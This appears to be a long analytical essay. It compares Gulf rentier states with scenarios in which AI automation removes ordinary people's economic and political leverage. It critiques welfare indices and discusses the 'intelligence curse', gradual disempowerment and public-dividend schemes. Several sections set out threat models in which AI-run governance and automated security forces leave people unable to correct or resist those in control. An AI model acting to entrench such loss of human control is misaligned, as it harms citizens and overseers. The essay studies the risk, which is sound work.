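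A ruler can raise a country's score by spending oil money now, and a democratic parliament can lower it by saving. Bannister and Mourmouras say the formula probably undervalues life in countries that save a lot and overstates consumption that cannot last. In an extension of the measure, they lower the consumption figures of countries that are running down their natural resources, which changes the ranking of several resource-dependent countries.

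Jones and Klenow partly defend their index in the *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (2016). They concede that it is a snapshot and can be too pessimistic about a country on its way to higher consumption, but they found that most differences in consumption shares between countries persist for a long time. This defence works better for Singapore, which has invested heavily for decades, than for an oil exporter that is exchanging oil in the ground for shares and bonds.

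The consumption figure also includes all government consumption, so it counts the salaries of soldiers and police as well as those of teachers and nurses. This matters in the Gulf, where governments have large security budgets and may use them against the people whose welfare the index is supposed to measure. Actual individual consumption excludes security spending, which makes it the better starting point for comparing autocracies.

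### Missing data on inequality

Singapore's inequality term is exactly zero because Jones and Klenow had no usable inequality data for the country and gave it the American value. They did the same where data on working hours were missing. This is a reasonable way to keep a country in the sample, but a zero for inequality can mean either that a country is as unequal as the United States or that it had no usable data.

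An emirate with Norway's income, savings, life expectancy and working hours, but no published figures on inequality, would score about 73 if the American value were filled in. If its inequality were actually close to Chile's, with a standard deviation of 0.9, the correct score would be about 60. Not collecting or publishing the data would therefore raise the emirate's score by about 13 points. In the research on oil and democracy, Lall found that such gaps are more common in authoritarian states, so the errors are unlikely to cancel out.

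### What a vote would have to be worth

Jones and Klenow leave political freedom out of their welfare measure and list it among the things that later work might add. According to the American Economic Association's summary, repression matters a lot to well-being, as refugee flows show. Migration as a whole doesn't clearly support this, though, because millions of people have moved to the Emirates, and very few of them went there to gain the right to vote.

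Some indices include freedom. The Social Progress Index leaves out GDP and counts personal freedom and choice alongside nutrition, medical care and access to information, according to the Economic Research Forum. The economist Martin Ravallion has criticised such "mashup indices" because the weights they give each item are arbitrary. Two people who weight freedom differently can produce opposite rankings from the same data.

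An alternative is to leave the weight open and calculate how large it would have to be to change the order. Say that having no voice is as bad for a person as losing a share p of their consumption. A country with less voice then ties with a country that has more when

p = 1 − (score of the country with more voice ÷ score of the country with less)

If voice is worth more than this, the original measure has misranked the two countries.

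| Less voice / more voice | Measure | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore / South Korea | GDP per person, 2007 | 50% |
| Singapore / South Korea | Consumption-equivalent welfare, 2007 | 20% |
| Qatar / Norway | GDP per person, 2024 | 16% |
| Emirates / Costa Rica | GDP per person, 2024 | over 60% |

Singapore's ranking above South Korea is much easier to dispute on consumption-equivalent welfare, a fuller measure than GDP. To offset Singapore's lead on this measure, the political difference between the two countries would have to be worth a fifth of a Singaporean's income, compared with half under GDP. A fifth is still a lot for a difference between two countries that both hold elections. Norway is already well ahead of Singapore on consumption-equivalent welfare, so ranking it higher doesn't require putting a value on political differences.

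The Emirates and Costa Rica are harder to compare. Few people would give up 60 per cent of their income for political rights, and someone who thinks Costa Rica is the better society probably has other reasons. Some of these, such as how each country distributes its income, belong in the consumption measure.

In a 2014 study, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot estimated how much weight people give to more than a hundred aspects of a good life, from health and income to freedom of speech. They asked roughly 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options, where one might offer more of some aspects and less of others, and inferred the weights from these choices. Aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom had high weights, as did happiness and life satisfaction. When respondents chose between national policies instead of outcomes for themselves,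 political rights were among the aspects that mattered most.

This is evidence that people value freedom for more than its effect on their mood, because life satisfaction was a separate item on the list. It does not give a value for p, because the weights compare improvements in people's ratings of each aspect, and a higher rating for "freedom" does not correspond to any particular number of votes or dollars. The choices were also hypothetical, and the respondents were Americans who already had political rights. Emiratis might choose differently, either because they value voice less or because they have never had the chance to learn how much they value it.

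If political voice has substantial value of its own, ranking by income probably puts countries with similar incomes, such as Qatar and Norway, in the wrong order. The incomes of the Emirates and Costa Rica are so far apart that this value would have to be implausibly large to reverse their order by itself.

### The price of insecurity

Comfort without power may also be insecure, and equation (7) omits that risk. It accounts for the chance of being born poor or dying young, but it uses this year's consumption to estimate consumption over a whole life.

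An invented example shows how one could put a value on the risk. People in a country consume 100 units a year, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the government permanently halves this amount. Utility is the logarithm of consumption, and people discount future benefits at 3 per cent a year.

The cut could come next year or in fifty years. Averaging over all the possible dates, and giving later years less weight, the share of the future that a person can expect to spend on reduced consumption is

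0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.03) = 0.4

Halving consumption lowers utility by ln 2, or 0.693, for as long as it lasts. The expected loss is therefore 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.277. A secure income that produced the same utility would be 100 × e^(−0.277), or about 76. An annual survey would record 100 every year until the cut.

The result depends mostly on how deep the cut is.

| Yearly chance of a cut | Value of 100 if the cut is 50% | Value of 100 if the cut is 10% |
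|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84 | 97 |
| 2% | 76 | 96 |
| 5% | 65 | 94 |

The Saudi tax rise of 2020, which cost households up to 9 per cent of their purchasing power, belongs in the right-hand column. Changes of that size barely affect a ranking. Losing citizenship belongs in the left-hand column or beyond it. In Kuwait, more than 4 per cent of citizens lost theirs in about two years. At that pace, the yearly risk would be around 2 per cent, though it is presumably much lower for long-established families and much higher for women naturalised through marriage.

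Logarithmic utility also assumes that people have a fairly mild dislike of risk. Jones and Klenow tried versions in which people mind low consumption more. With a common version of this kind, in which utility is minus one divided by consumption, the 76 in the example falls to 71.

Democracies cut benefits too, so only the difference in risk can justify changing how two countries rank. If the yearly chance of consumption halving is 1 per cent in the democracy and 2 per cent in the autocracy, 100 units of consumption are worth 84 in the democracy and 76 in the autocracy. The autocracy's 24 per cent loss is then only about 10 per cent relative to the democracy. For this adjustment to move South Korea above Singapore, Singaporeans would need to face a yearly risk of about 1.5 per cent of losing half their consumption while South Koreans faced none. Nothing in the recent history of either country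 suggests such a gap.

In the Gulf, a 2 per cent risk of halving everyone's consumption looks too high on past evidence, because the monarchies protected most citizens through the oil price crashes of the 1980s and 2014. Those falls in price were temporary, however. Oil income has not yet fallen for good, so thirty or forty years of data are little help in estimating the chance of a deep and permanent cut in consumption when it does. Voters could not prevent that loss of income either, but they could influence who bears it.

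### Counting the people who do the work

The numbers here are invented because there are few good figures on what citizens and foreigners in the Gulf each consume, but the share of citizens is close to that in the United Arab Emirates.

| Group | Share of residents | Consumption per person |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 15% | 120 |
| Foreign professionals | 25% | 80 |
| Foreign labourers | 60% | 20 |

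Average consumption in the emirate is 50, but citizens consume more than twice that and labourers less than half. Someone with logarithmic utility who did not know which group they would belong to would value this society at 37. They would value a democracy with the same average and Norway's level of inequality at about 44. The two societies rank equally on average consumption, and the emirate is far ahead if only its citizens are counted. The logarithmic measure, which counts all residents equally, puts the democracy ahead by about a fifth.

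Using the American value in place of missing inequality data would give the emirate about 40, which is roughly 9 per cent too high. The true error would be larger because people within each group also differ.

The case against the emirate is weaker than it looks from these figures, however, because labourers in the Gulf send much of their pay to their families, and national accounts record that spending in India or Nepal. If each labourer earned 30 and sent 10 home, counting the whole 30 would raise the emirate's value from 37 to 47 and put it slightly ahead of the democracy. Whether to count that money depends partly on the ranking's purpose. A ranking of where people live comfortably should probably leave it out, since paying for his daughter's schooling in Kathmandu does not make a labourer comfortable in a room he shares with seven others. The money should count in a ranking of how much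 good a society does. The economist Glen Weyl argued in 2018 that the Gulf monarchies reduce global inequality more than rich democracies do, because they admit so many poor workers relative to their own populations.

Jones and Klenow's measure also fits the Gulf badly because it is based on an imaginary person who lives a whole life as a random resident, and hardly anyone spends a whole life in the Emirates. Most foreigners arrive as healthy adults and leave when they stop working. Many of their later illnesses and deaths therefore happen elsewhere, so life expectancy figures for the Gulf may overstate how long these migrants live.

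Economists can apply the method to groups within a country if they have the data. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarises a 2025 study by Jones, Jean-Felix Brouillette and Klenow that did this for Black and White Americans and added imprisonment to the welfare measure. In 2022 average consumption was 16 per cent lower for Black Americans than for White Americans, and welfare was 41 per cent lower. A similar study of citizens and migrants in the Gulf could include deportation, or the years that parents spend away from their children, but the authorities would need to release household data by nationality.

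The coverage problem is the clearest case of misranking, because identifying it does not require judging the worth of voting or predicting the future. A measure meant to describe a whole society fails to do so if its average hides most residents' circumstances. The remedy is better data on income and consumption. Adding a score for democracy would not help much, because the migrants would have no vote in most democracies either.

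### The reply from satisfied citizens

Defenders of the Gulf's high rankings can point out that Emirati citizens rated their lives at 7.11 in 2014–2016, above the American average, and that the average for all residents of Saudi Arabia now matches the American one. If people are content with the system they live under, the defenders can argue, an economist who lowers their score because they lack a vote is replacing their judgement with the economist's own. For a similar reason, Helliwell and colleagues rank countries by what people say about their own lives rather than by an index, which they say would reflect the researchers' opinions about what to include.

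Guarded survey answers may explain some of the reported satisfaction, but probably not most of it. The reply is therefore a serious answer to the argument from intrinsic value, at least in the form most people find persuasive. If Emiratis do not feel the lack of a vote, a large penalty for it needs a justification other than their unhappiness. Philosophers who think self-government is good for people whether or not they notice will not be persuaded. The choices that Benjamin and colleagues recorded partly support these philosophers, since people put weight on freedom even when life satisfaction was a separate option. The reply is strongest against imposing a penalty of 50 or 60 per cent on a contented population.

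Citizens' satisfaction is no evidence of how migrant labourers in the same country fare. Surveys also miss many of the labourers who fared worst, because they have already gone home.

Satisfaction today cannot show that the comfort will last. Many Emiratis also expect their lives to be good in the future, which suggests that they are not worried about losing what they have. Their confidence may be justified, given how long the benefits have lasted, but people can misjudge a risk that depends on decisions they do not see and cannot influence. A Kuwaiti widow could have sincerely rated her life at 8 in 2023 and still have lost her nationality, her state job and her right to free health care two years later.

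## The argument that AI could create rentier states, and its limits

If machines did nearly all valuable work, governments everywhere might need their people as little as Qatar's rulers need Qataris. Drago and Laine (2025) give the best-known version of this argument in their essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. They fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work better than people can, will lead to a post-labour economy, in which most people cannot live on wages. They named the problem after the resource curse.

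### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think that states and companies look after ordinary people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power, whether by voting or by revolt. AI would weaken both reasons in four steps:

1. AI replaces labour. Companies stop hiring junior staff, then lay off more senior people, and robots eventually take over physical work.
2. Government revenue comes from the owners of AI. Wages bring in little tax, so states live on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use their systems.
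3. Rulers gain nothing by investing in people. Educating a child no longer produces a future taxpayer, and a state that taxed AI heavily to support its people might fall behind its rivals.
4. People lose the means to object. They cannot strike if nobody needs their work, influence companies if they have nothing to spend, or threaten a government whose machines can stop any revolt.

People would then depend on the charity of whoever controlled AI.

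Economists disagree about whether wages will collapse. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can rise for ever if automation is slow enough, but collapse once machines can do every task. Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, guessed there was about a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence before 2045. Daniel Susskind thinks people may want to keep humans in some jobs, such as teaching and medicine. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well prefer human teachers, but nobody will have an incentive to fund the schools. This reply assumes that rulers have already stopped investing in people, so it will not persuade anyone who expects voters to keep the schools open.

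By late 2026 AI had made it harder to start a career in some occupations, but it had not caused mass unemployment. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, while experienced workers saw no such fall. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) misreports this as a 16 per cent rise in unemployment in exposed early-career jobs. In November 2026, *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* still treated the automation of a wide set of tasks as something to expect in the near future.

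Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. By this test, the intelligence curse has hardly begun. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas Drago and Laine put oil's share at about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment supplied just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 per cent in Britain.

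### Taxes, security forces and law

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a sudden leap in AI or a plot to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well because these systems needed people to function. They expect governments to replace people with AI because it is cheaper, because rival states are doing the same, and because machines do not form factions or take bribes. Each replacement may look sensible, but together they could leave citizens with no influence.

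Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. This is the least well-supported part of the chapter. Experiments suggest that paying tax makes people only somewhat more demanding of their government, Saudi Arabia's value-added tax has not led to a movement for an elected parliament, and students in Timor-Leste protested over how politicians spent oil money. Kulveit and colleagues also say that the need for educated workers helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. That need probably did contribute, but American protection and the ruling parties' confidence that they could survive an election mattered too.

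Governments also need people to serve as soldiers and police. A ruler who treats the population too badly risks losing the loyalty of forces recruited from it, and individual soldiers can refuse an order. When President Yoon of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted the order down. The constitutional court later said parliament had been able to do so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties half-heartedly. Machines in their place would not have held back unless someone had designed them to.

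Finally, governments need people to write, interpret and enforce laws, and these officials and judges use their own judgement. If AI took over much of this work, the law could become so complicated that nobody could challenge a decision without AI's help. Some autocracies already prevent legal challenges by simpler means. Kuwait's ordinary courts, for instance, do not review decisions about nationality. The change would therefore matter most in countries where judges still rule against governments, as South Korea's did when they removed Yoon from office.

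Governments could tax AI and share the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this may move the problem rather than solve it. People who live on state payments have no economic leverage over the state, while the state has a great deal of leverage over them. The Kuwaiti dissident's family was in the same position when the interior minister reportedly threatened the dissident's father with the loss of the family's citizenship.

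### Destitution, or comfort without power

The comparison with oil states supports two forecasts that writers often treat as one. In the first, people lose their income and nobody replaces it. In the second, they live comfortably on what the owners of AI or the state choose to give them, but cannot influence that choice. Equatorial Guinea during its oil boom is a model for the first and the United Arab Emirates for the second, so evidence for one forecast may count against the other.

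In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine mainly forecast destitution. They write that most people will not be able to support themselves, and that at worst "no one will step in to save them". But an earlier chapter describes a best case that resembles a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone has a high standard of living and hardly anyone without capital can change anything. In a later chapter, Drago and Laine accept that abundance might leave people materially well-off after they have lost power, but doubt that this would last, because neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point.

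Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also describes mass destitution, but calls it an unlikely extreme. In that scenario, economic and political elites would no longer need ordinary people's work, so they would have no reason to support a basic income and might undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho adds a mechanism that has no close parallel in the oil states. People who expect to lose to AI may stop learning difficult skills and may have fewer successful people to learn from. This would make them easier to replace, and total output might even shrink.

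Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between two outcomes. Under what they call relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy, and they may also enjoy lower crime and better public services. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think both are possible but don't estimate how likely either is.

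The Chinese sociologist Sun Liping forecasts comfort without power in a July 2026 essay, 要警惕技术乌托邦主义 ("Beware of technological utopianism"). Sun compares the Gulf monarchies with an economy that combines AI and universal basic income, meaning regular cash paid to everyone by the state. Income from automation, like income from oil, would not depend on most people's work. A government that paid its people instead of taxing them would not have to answer to them, and the payments would buy their obedience. Sun calls this the ultimate form of the rentier state and expects its people to have even less bargaining power than Gulf citizens. Sun does not assume that AI's owners will share the wealth, but argues that people could lose their political power even if they did.

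Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, likewise suggests that elites might keep providing basic services after automation, as Gulf rulers do. Such states could be the most stable autocracies because they would have popular support. But a ruler whose machines had made revolt impossible would need that support less, so this prediction fits a partly automated state better than a fully automated one.

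Comfort without power would count as a success in a growth model that measures only consumption. Economists often judge a path of growth by the sum Σβᵗu(cₜ), where cₜ is consumption per person in year t, u is the utility people get from it, and β discounts later years. If AI permanently doubled everyone's consumption, the sum would rise by the same amount whether voters or a company had decided on the payments. Including leisure, as Jones and Klenow do, would raise the total further, because hardly anyone would have to work. In one model that Carvalho cites, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, AI that automates research can produce infinite income per person in a finite time, and losing political voice would not lower that result. The economy could be "thriving by traditional metrics", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, while people lost control of it.

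### What these writers get wrong about oil states

Irwin and colleagues support their case for taxing AI by stating that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman, which both score well on human development. By 2010, child mortality in Oman was far below the Middle Eastern average. Venezuela has suffered mass poverty since its economy collapsed in the 2010s. Drago and Laine give a similar list of rentier states that also includes Norway, but they attribute abject poverty to "many cases" and not to those countries in particular.

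Drago and Laine's main example of poverty is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where almost three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion of minerals in the ground. But unmined minerals bring in no revenue. By Drago and Laine's own figures, the government gets about a third of its income from mining, and they quote the World Bank blaming a long history of conflict and authoritarian rule. Congo is evidence that a country can be poor despite its natural resources, but it tells us much less about what a government does when it has plenty of money and doesn't need its people. Equatorial Guinea, which they also mention, would have been a better example.

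Drago and Laine also rely on the part of Eibl and Hertog's theory with the least evidence, the prediction that oil-rich rulers will neglect people who do not threaten them. Neglect may still be what an unthreatened ruler would choose, but the evidence from oil states does not show that it is the normal result.

Sun's description of the Gulf is closer to the facts. Its governments do collect taxes, but these amount to less than 5 per cent of GDP, compared with about 25 per cent in advanced economies, according to IMF calculations cited by the Belfer Center. However, Sun's claim that money has replaced the demand for a political voice goes further than the evidence. Thousands of Saudis petitioned for an elected parliament in 2011, and the authorities have since arrested many critics. If people stay quiet out of fear, a basic income would not have the same effect in a country where they could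 speak freely.

The Gulf cases therefore make comfort without power more plausible than destitution. But AI differs from oil in several ways that could change this prediction.

### Whether anyone would earn a rent from AI

An oil state earns a rent because nobody can make more oil fields like Saudi Arabia's. But several companies can build similar AI systems, and competition between them could drive prices down. Drago and Laine imagine a system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, instead of a salary of at least $50,000. Suppose the system also costs $10,000 a year to run. A single supplier could charge almost $50,000 and keep nearly $40,000 as rent. If rival suppliers cut the price to about $10,000, the saving would go to the businesses that used the system, and then to their customers if those businesses also competed.

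This counts against the prediction that AI companies will become enormously rich by collecting rents from the whole economy. Carvalho accepts that the danger of a few companies dominating the economy and politics depends on how well they can keep competitors out. But competition does not give the junior employee the job back, and cheap goods are little use to people with no income. Rents might also move to things that remain scarce, such as land and energy, whose owners Drago and Laine expect to do very well. Competition would probably spread the gains more widely among people with property, without restoring anyone's economic leverage.

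### Whether the money would reach the government

Since the 1970s, oil income has mostly gone straight to governments. AI income goes to companies first, and governments have to tax it. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* describes a government's deficit, as a share of national output, by the equation

b = s_E − τ_L s_L − τ_K(1 − s_L) − τ_C(1 − s_E) − τ

Here s_E is spending on public services such as health and education, and s_L is the share of output that goes to labour. The tax rates on labour, capital and private consumption are τ_L, τ_K and τ_C, and τ stands for all other taxes minus transfers and other spending. Governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so the deficit grows when income moves from workers to the owners of machines. If the rates were 40 per cent on labour and 20 per cent on capital, a fall in labour's share from 60 to 30 per cent would raise the deficit by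 6 per cent of output.

Growth could make up for this. If output doubled at the same time, those two taxes would bring in over 60 per cent more than before, although the government would also have many more people to support. A government could raise taxes on capital too, but companies can move their profits abroad, and many countries have no large AI companies to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) therefore treats the share of AI's intellectual property that foreigners own as crucial.

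A country that imports its AI may be most like an oil producer before the 1970s, when Western companies kept much of the profit. Andersen and Ross found that oil had no visible effect in that period on whether dictatorships became democratic. A government without AI income would not be a rentier state and would still want its people's taxes, but they might have little left to tax. Its people could become destitute because the state was too poor to help them, even if it wanted to.

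In a country that was home to very profitable AI companies, the government would depend on them instead of on its citizens. Dorrell warns that it might then respond mainly to their interests. Carvalho suggests that companies could even threaten to cut off a country's access to AI, which would be the equivalent of a national strike. No company in Qatar has comparable power over the emir, because the state owns the gas. The danger is that AI companies would gain power over both citizens and governments, which rentier state theory hardly considers.

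### An income that does not run out

Oil states have to prepare for the end of oil, and Drago and Laine think this gives their rulers a reason to develop people's skills. They mention Saudi Arabia, which has tried to reform its treatment of women while diversifying its economy. The Baker Institute (2026) similarly attributes some of the Gulf monarchies' long-term planning to revenue that is volatile and finite. AI will not run out, so a government funded by it would never need to make its people productive again.

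The loss may be smaller than Drago and Laine suggest, because diversification has given citizens little political voice. More Saudi women have jobs, but they still have no national parliament to vote for, and the Emirati campaign for self-reliance mainly made citizens more patriotic. Preparing for life after oil has given some people a little more economic leverage, and a permanent income from AI would remove the prospect of such gains.

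A lasting income would also make comfort more secure. Gulf rulers have protected most of their citizens during temporary falls in the oil price, but oil income may one day end for good. AI income should not run out like this, although it could fluctuate, and companies would have to keep replacing their computers. A ruler with a growing income has less need to cut benefits, which makes destitution less likely and comfort without power more likely to last.

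### Governments that need neither workers nor soldiers

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse because every Gulf monarchy still needs people to build its roads, run its hospitals and guard its palaces, while an AI state might not. Rulers who need large armies have often had to give people something in return. Von Knebel notes that most European laws on universal suffrage passed around the time of major wars, when governments were asking ordinary people to fight.

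However, citizens in the richest Gulf states are less necessary than these arguments imply. For an Emirati ruler, deportable foreign workers already do much of what AI would do in a post-labour economy. Most Emirati citizens have state jobs, many of which the economy could manage without, and they still live comfortably. A ruler who does not need people's labour will therefore not necessarily stop supporting them.

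The comparison has two weaknesses. Gulf citizens serve in the army, the police and the civil service, so rulers still need their loyalty. They are also a small group with a lot of money to share. Qatar's oil and gas money would provide much less for each person if the state shared it equally with foreign workers. An AI economy might be rich enough to support everyone, but a government could decide that only some people qualified for support.

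Bahrain has shown that a ruler can put down a revolt without relying on the loyalty of most citizens. The monarchy had long recruited Sunni foreigners into its police, partly because it distrusted the Shia majority, and in 2011 brought in troops and police from Saudi Arabia and the Emirates to help crush mass protests. The state did not then abandon its welfare services. Its neighbours, who may have feared that the unrest would spread, helped it pay for them by promising $10 billion in aid. Automated forces would give a ruler similar protection more cheaply and without needing friendly neighbours.

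### If revolt became impossible

Automated coercion is the strongest reason to think an AI state might treat people worse than the Gulf monarchies do. In Desai and colleagues' model, a ruler whose machines could defeat any uprising would offer citizens neither money nor influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on them.

Drago and Laine give three reasons why rulers' fear of revolt will not protect people. Rulers would still have an incentive to neglect them; a ruler who had made concessions could return to repression; and AI would let the state detect nearly every threat and defeat armed uprisings with drones. Oman kept its welfare services long after the rebellion, which is evidence that such concessions can last. But its record offers little reassurance about a state with fully automated security forces, where people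 could not effectively oppose cuts.

AI could also weaken governments. Drago and Laine take their picture of an all-seeing state from *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). Bullock and colleagues think AI could push a free society toward what Acemoglu and Robinson call a "despotic Leviathan", by giving the state unprecedented powers of surveillance, or toward an "absent Leviathan", by spreading so widely that private groups become too powerful to govern. Von Knebel considers the possibility that such groups will get autonomous weapons, which would again give rulers a reason to fear people outside the state.

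That fear might not lead a ruler to build schools and clinics. In Eibl and Hertog's account, public services work by winning over a mass movement's supporters, and a small group with drones has few supporters. The ruler would be more likely to hunt down the group's members or pay off its leader.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy. Countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, though fairly well armed, needed NATO's air power to overthrow Gaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor measure of how much a government fears its people. The protesters who won direct presidential elections in South Korea in 1987 did not need guns, because there were too many of them to ignore and the government was reluctant to use the army. Automation could remove that kind of pressure too.

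No state's security forces can yet do without people. The Gulf monarchies may provide an early test, because they are investing heavily in AI and already restrict political opposition. Tech Policy Press' *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* describes rulers who remember the uprisings of 2011. If their governments became much harder to overthrow and still kept up welfare spending, that would count against the gloomier prediction.

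### Democracies with the vote already in place

AI is arriving in many countries that are already democracies, whereas oil reached the Gulf before most people there could vote. This is probably the most hopeful difference between AI and oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Wiens and colleagues also found that resource income helped autocracies survive but had no clear effect on democracies.

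Norway is the usual example of an oil-rich democracy. Drago and Laine think few countries can copy it, because its strong institutions came before the oil and freedom has been declining worldwide for nearly two decades. Even Norway still needs its people's work and taxes. No democracy, except perhaps Timor-Leste, has yet relied for long almost entirely on income that didn't come from its voters' work. Lall's evidence that oil has made democracies less stable since 1980 is another reason for caution.

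Elections could also continue while votes mattered less. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Voters and their representatives might then not understand decisions well enough to change them. Von Knebel worries more that the rich will turn against democracy, because they have the most to lose from redistribution and would no longer need anyone else's work. He cites research by Boese and colleagues which found that only about one in five democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid a complete breakdown.

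Citizens of today's democracies have economic leverage that Omanis lacked when oil was discovered, and they will keep some of it for as long as automation is incomplete. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scripts by striking in 2023, and American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban they had demanded. Governments also find it harder to close a school that voters' children attend than never to build one. People who see their jobs disappearing could use their votes and strikes to obtain stronger guarantees before they lose their leverage.

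They might use it badly. The screenwriters and dockworkers were protecting their jobs, and a country could spend years defending particular occupations without protecting elections, courts or control of the security forces. Rapid unemployment could also make voters more willing to support a leader who promised to get rid of such institutions. Still, the starting point is much better than that of most oil states.

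### Pensioners and other people whose work is not needed

Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that essentially every developed country makes large payments to the old, the disabled and the destitute. These payments would have stopped long ago if governments cared only about people who could produce something. Trammell and Ho conclude that a society could go on supporting unproductive people indefinitely, and that it may be too fatalistic to think collapse is inevitable.

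Trammell and Ho also explain how such support could last even if it depended on the rich. A rich person who cheats on taxes today faces a legal system that other taxpayers fund, and each of them pays partly because the others would act against anyone who did not. Robot owners could keep one another paying in much the same way. But Trammell and Ho admit that a shock, or a new agreement among the rich, could end this arrangement. By the same logic, people could live on philanthropy forever if robot owners demanded it of each other, but nobody proposes relying on that. This is why Trammell and Ho go on to consider giving people control of the machines.

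The strongest answer to the pensioner example is that pensioners live among voters and workers who expect to need the same support. A 40-year-old worker who votes to cut pensions is voting against an income that she will probably want in 25 years and that her parents may already need. Most pensioners can also say that they paid for their pensions through decades of work. Disabled people have less political weight, but any voter could become disabled. People who neither vote in a country nor share its citizens' prospects usually get far less from it. For example, rich countries give well under half a per cent of their national income in foreign aid, although many of the recipients are much poorer than pensioners in those countries.

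In a post-labour democracy nearly everyone would need support, so recipients could in principle outvote the owners of AI. This would give them more electoral power than pensioners have now. But pensioners also benefit from the leverage of workers, who can strike and whose taxes the government needs. Without that leverage, payments would depend much more on whether the owners and the security forces accepted the result of a vote.

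AI might at least make it cheap for its owners to support everyone else. If it made the economy ten times larger, 3 per cent of output would equal 30 per cent of today's, which is more than most rich countries spend on all their social programmes. Even fairly selfish owners might pay that much to avoid trouble or to think well of themselves. The calculation fails if AI drives up the price of land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because the same payment would then buy much less housing and food. If those prices stay reasonable, a little goodwill could prevent destitution, but it would not give recipients any say over how long the payments lasted.

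## Dividends and public ownership of AI capital compared with the oil cases

In 2026, AI companies and politicians in the United States proposed several ways to give the public a share of AI's profits. Trammell and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, rank such schemes by how much control they give people over the companies and machines that produce the income.

Philanthropy gives people the least control, because the owners decide what to hand over and to whom. With a universal basic income, people can influence AI companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested funding such an income through taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, according to Fortune (2026). But a government's power to tax and regulate a company weakens if the company moves abroad. A sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned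 investment fund) that holds shares in the company keeps its votes and dividends wherever the company goes. Universal basic capital gives everyone income-bearing assets, such as shares in AI companies, so people can vote as shareholders and collect dividends without going through the state.

Trammell and Ho also imagine people owning machines fitted with a "kill switch" that lets the owner direct, shut down or destroy them. Owners could then withhold their machines' work, much as strikers withhold their own.

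The order is not strict, because a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than they would have as millions of scattered shareholders, and some shares carry no votes.

### The offers of 2026

On 18 October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund to hold 5 per cent of the company's shares. The fund might donate to charities or pay particular groups directly, and one example given of its purpose was addressing AI's effects on workers. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) reports that the commitment was subject to stockholder approval, but that eight days later Anthropic said it had already contributed 846.8 million shares, without mentioning a vote. The board may add up to 2 per cent more each time the share price settles 50 per cent above the last milestone. Anthropic sold shares at $83 when it went public in November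 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). At that price, the fund's stake was worth about $70 billion.

The fund's shares carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The fund is a subsidiary that Anthropic owns outright. Until the board approves a governance structure, the board decides what the fund pays out and can sell the shares. Cellini points out in *A Share of the Rent* (2026) that a private foundation would have to pay out 5 per cent a year, but this kind of company has no such requirement. The board could therefore leave the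 money unspent for years.

Elon Musk's offer comes closer to universal basic capital. In October he promised every child in America one share in his rocket company, SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI in February. On 25 November he raised this to two, one from SpaceX and one from himself. The gift would be worth nearly $18 billion, or about $255 per child (Lin, *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, 2026). Musk said on 6 December that SpaceX's shares could start to arrive within a week (The News International, *Elon Musk promises free SpaceX shares for children through Trump Accounts*, 2026). He cannot transfer his own until June 2027.

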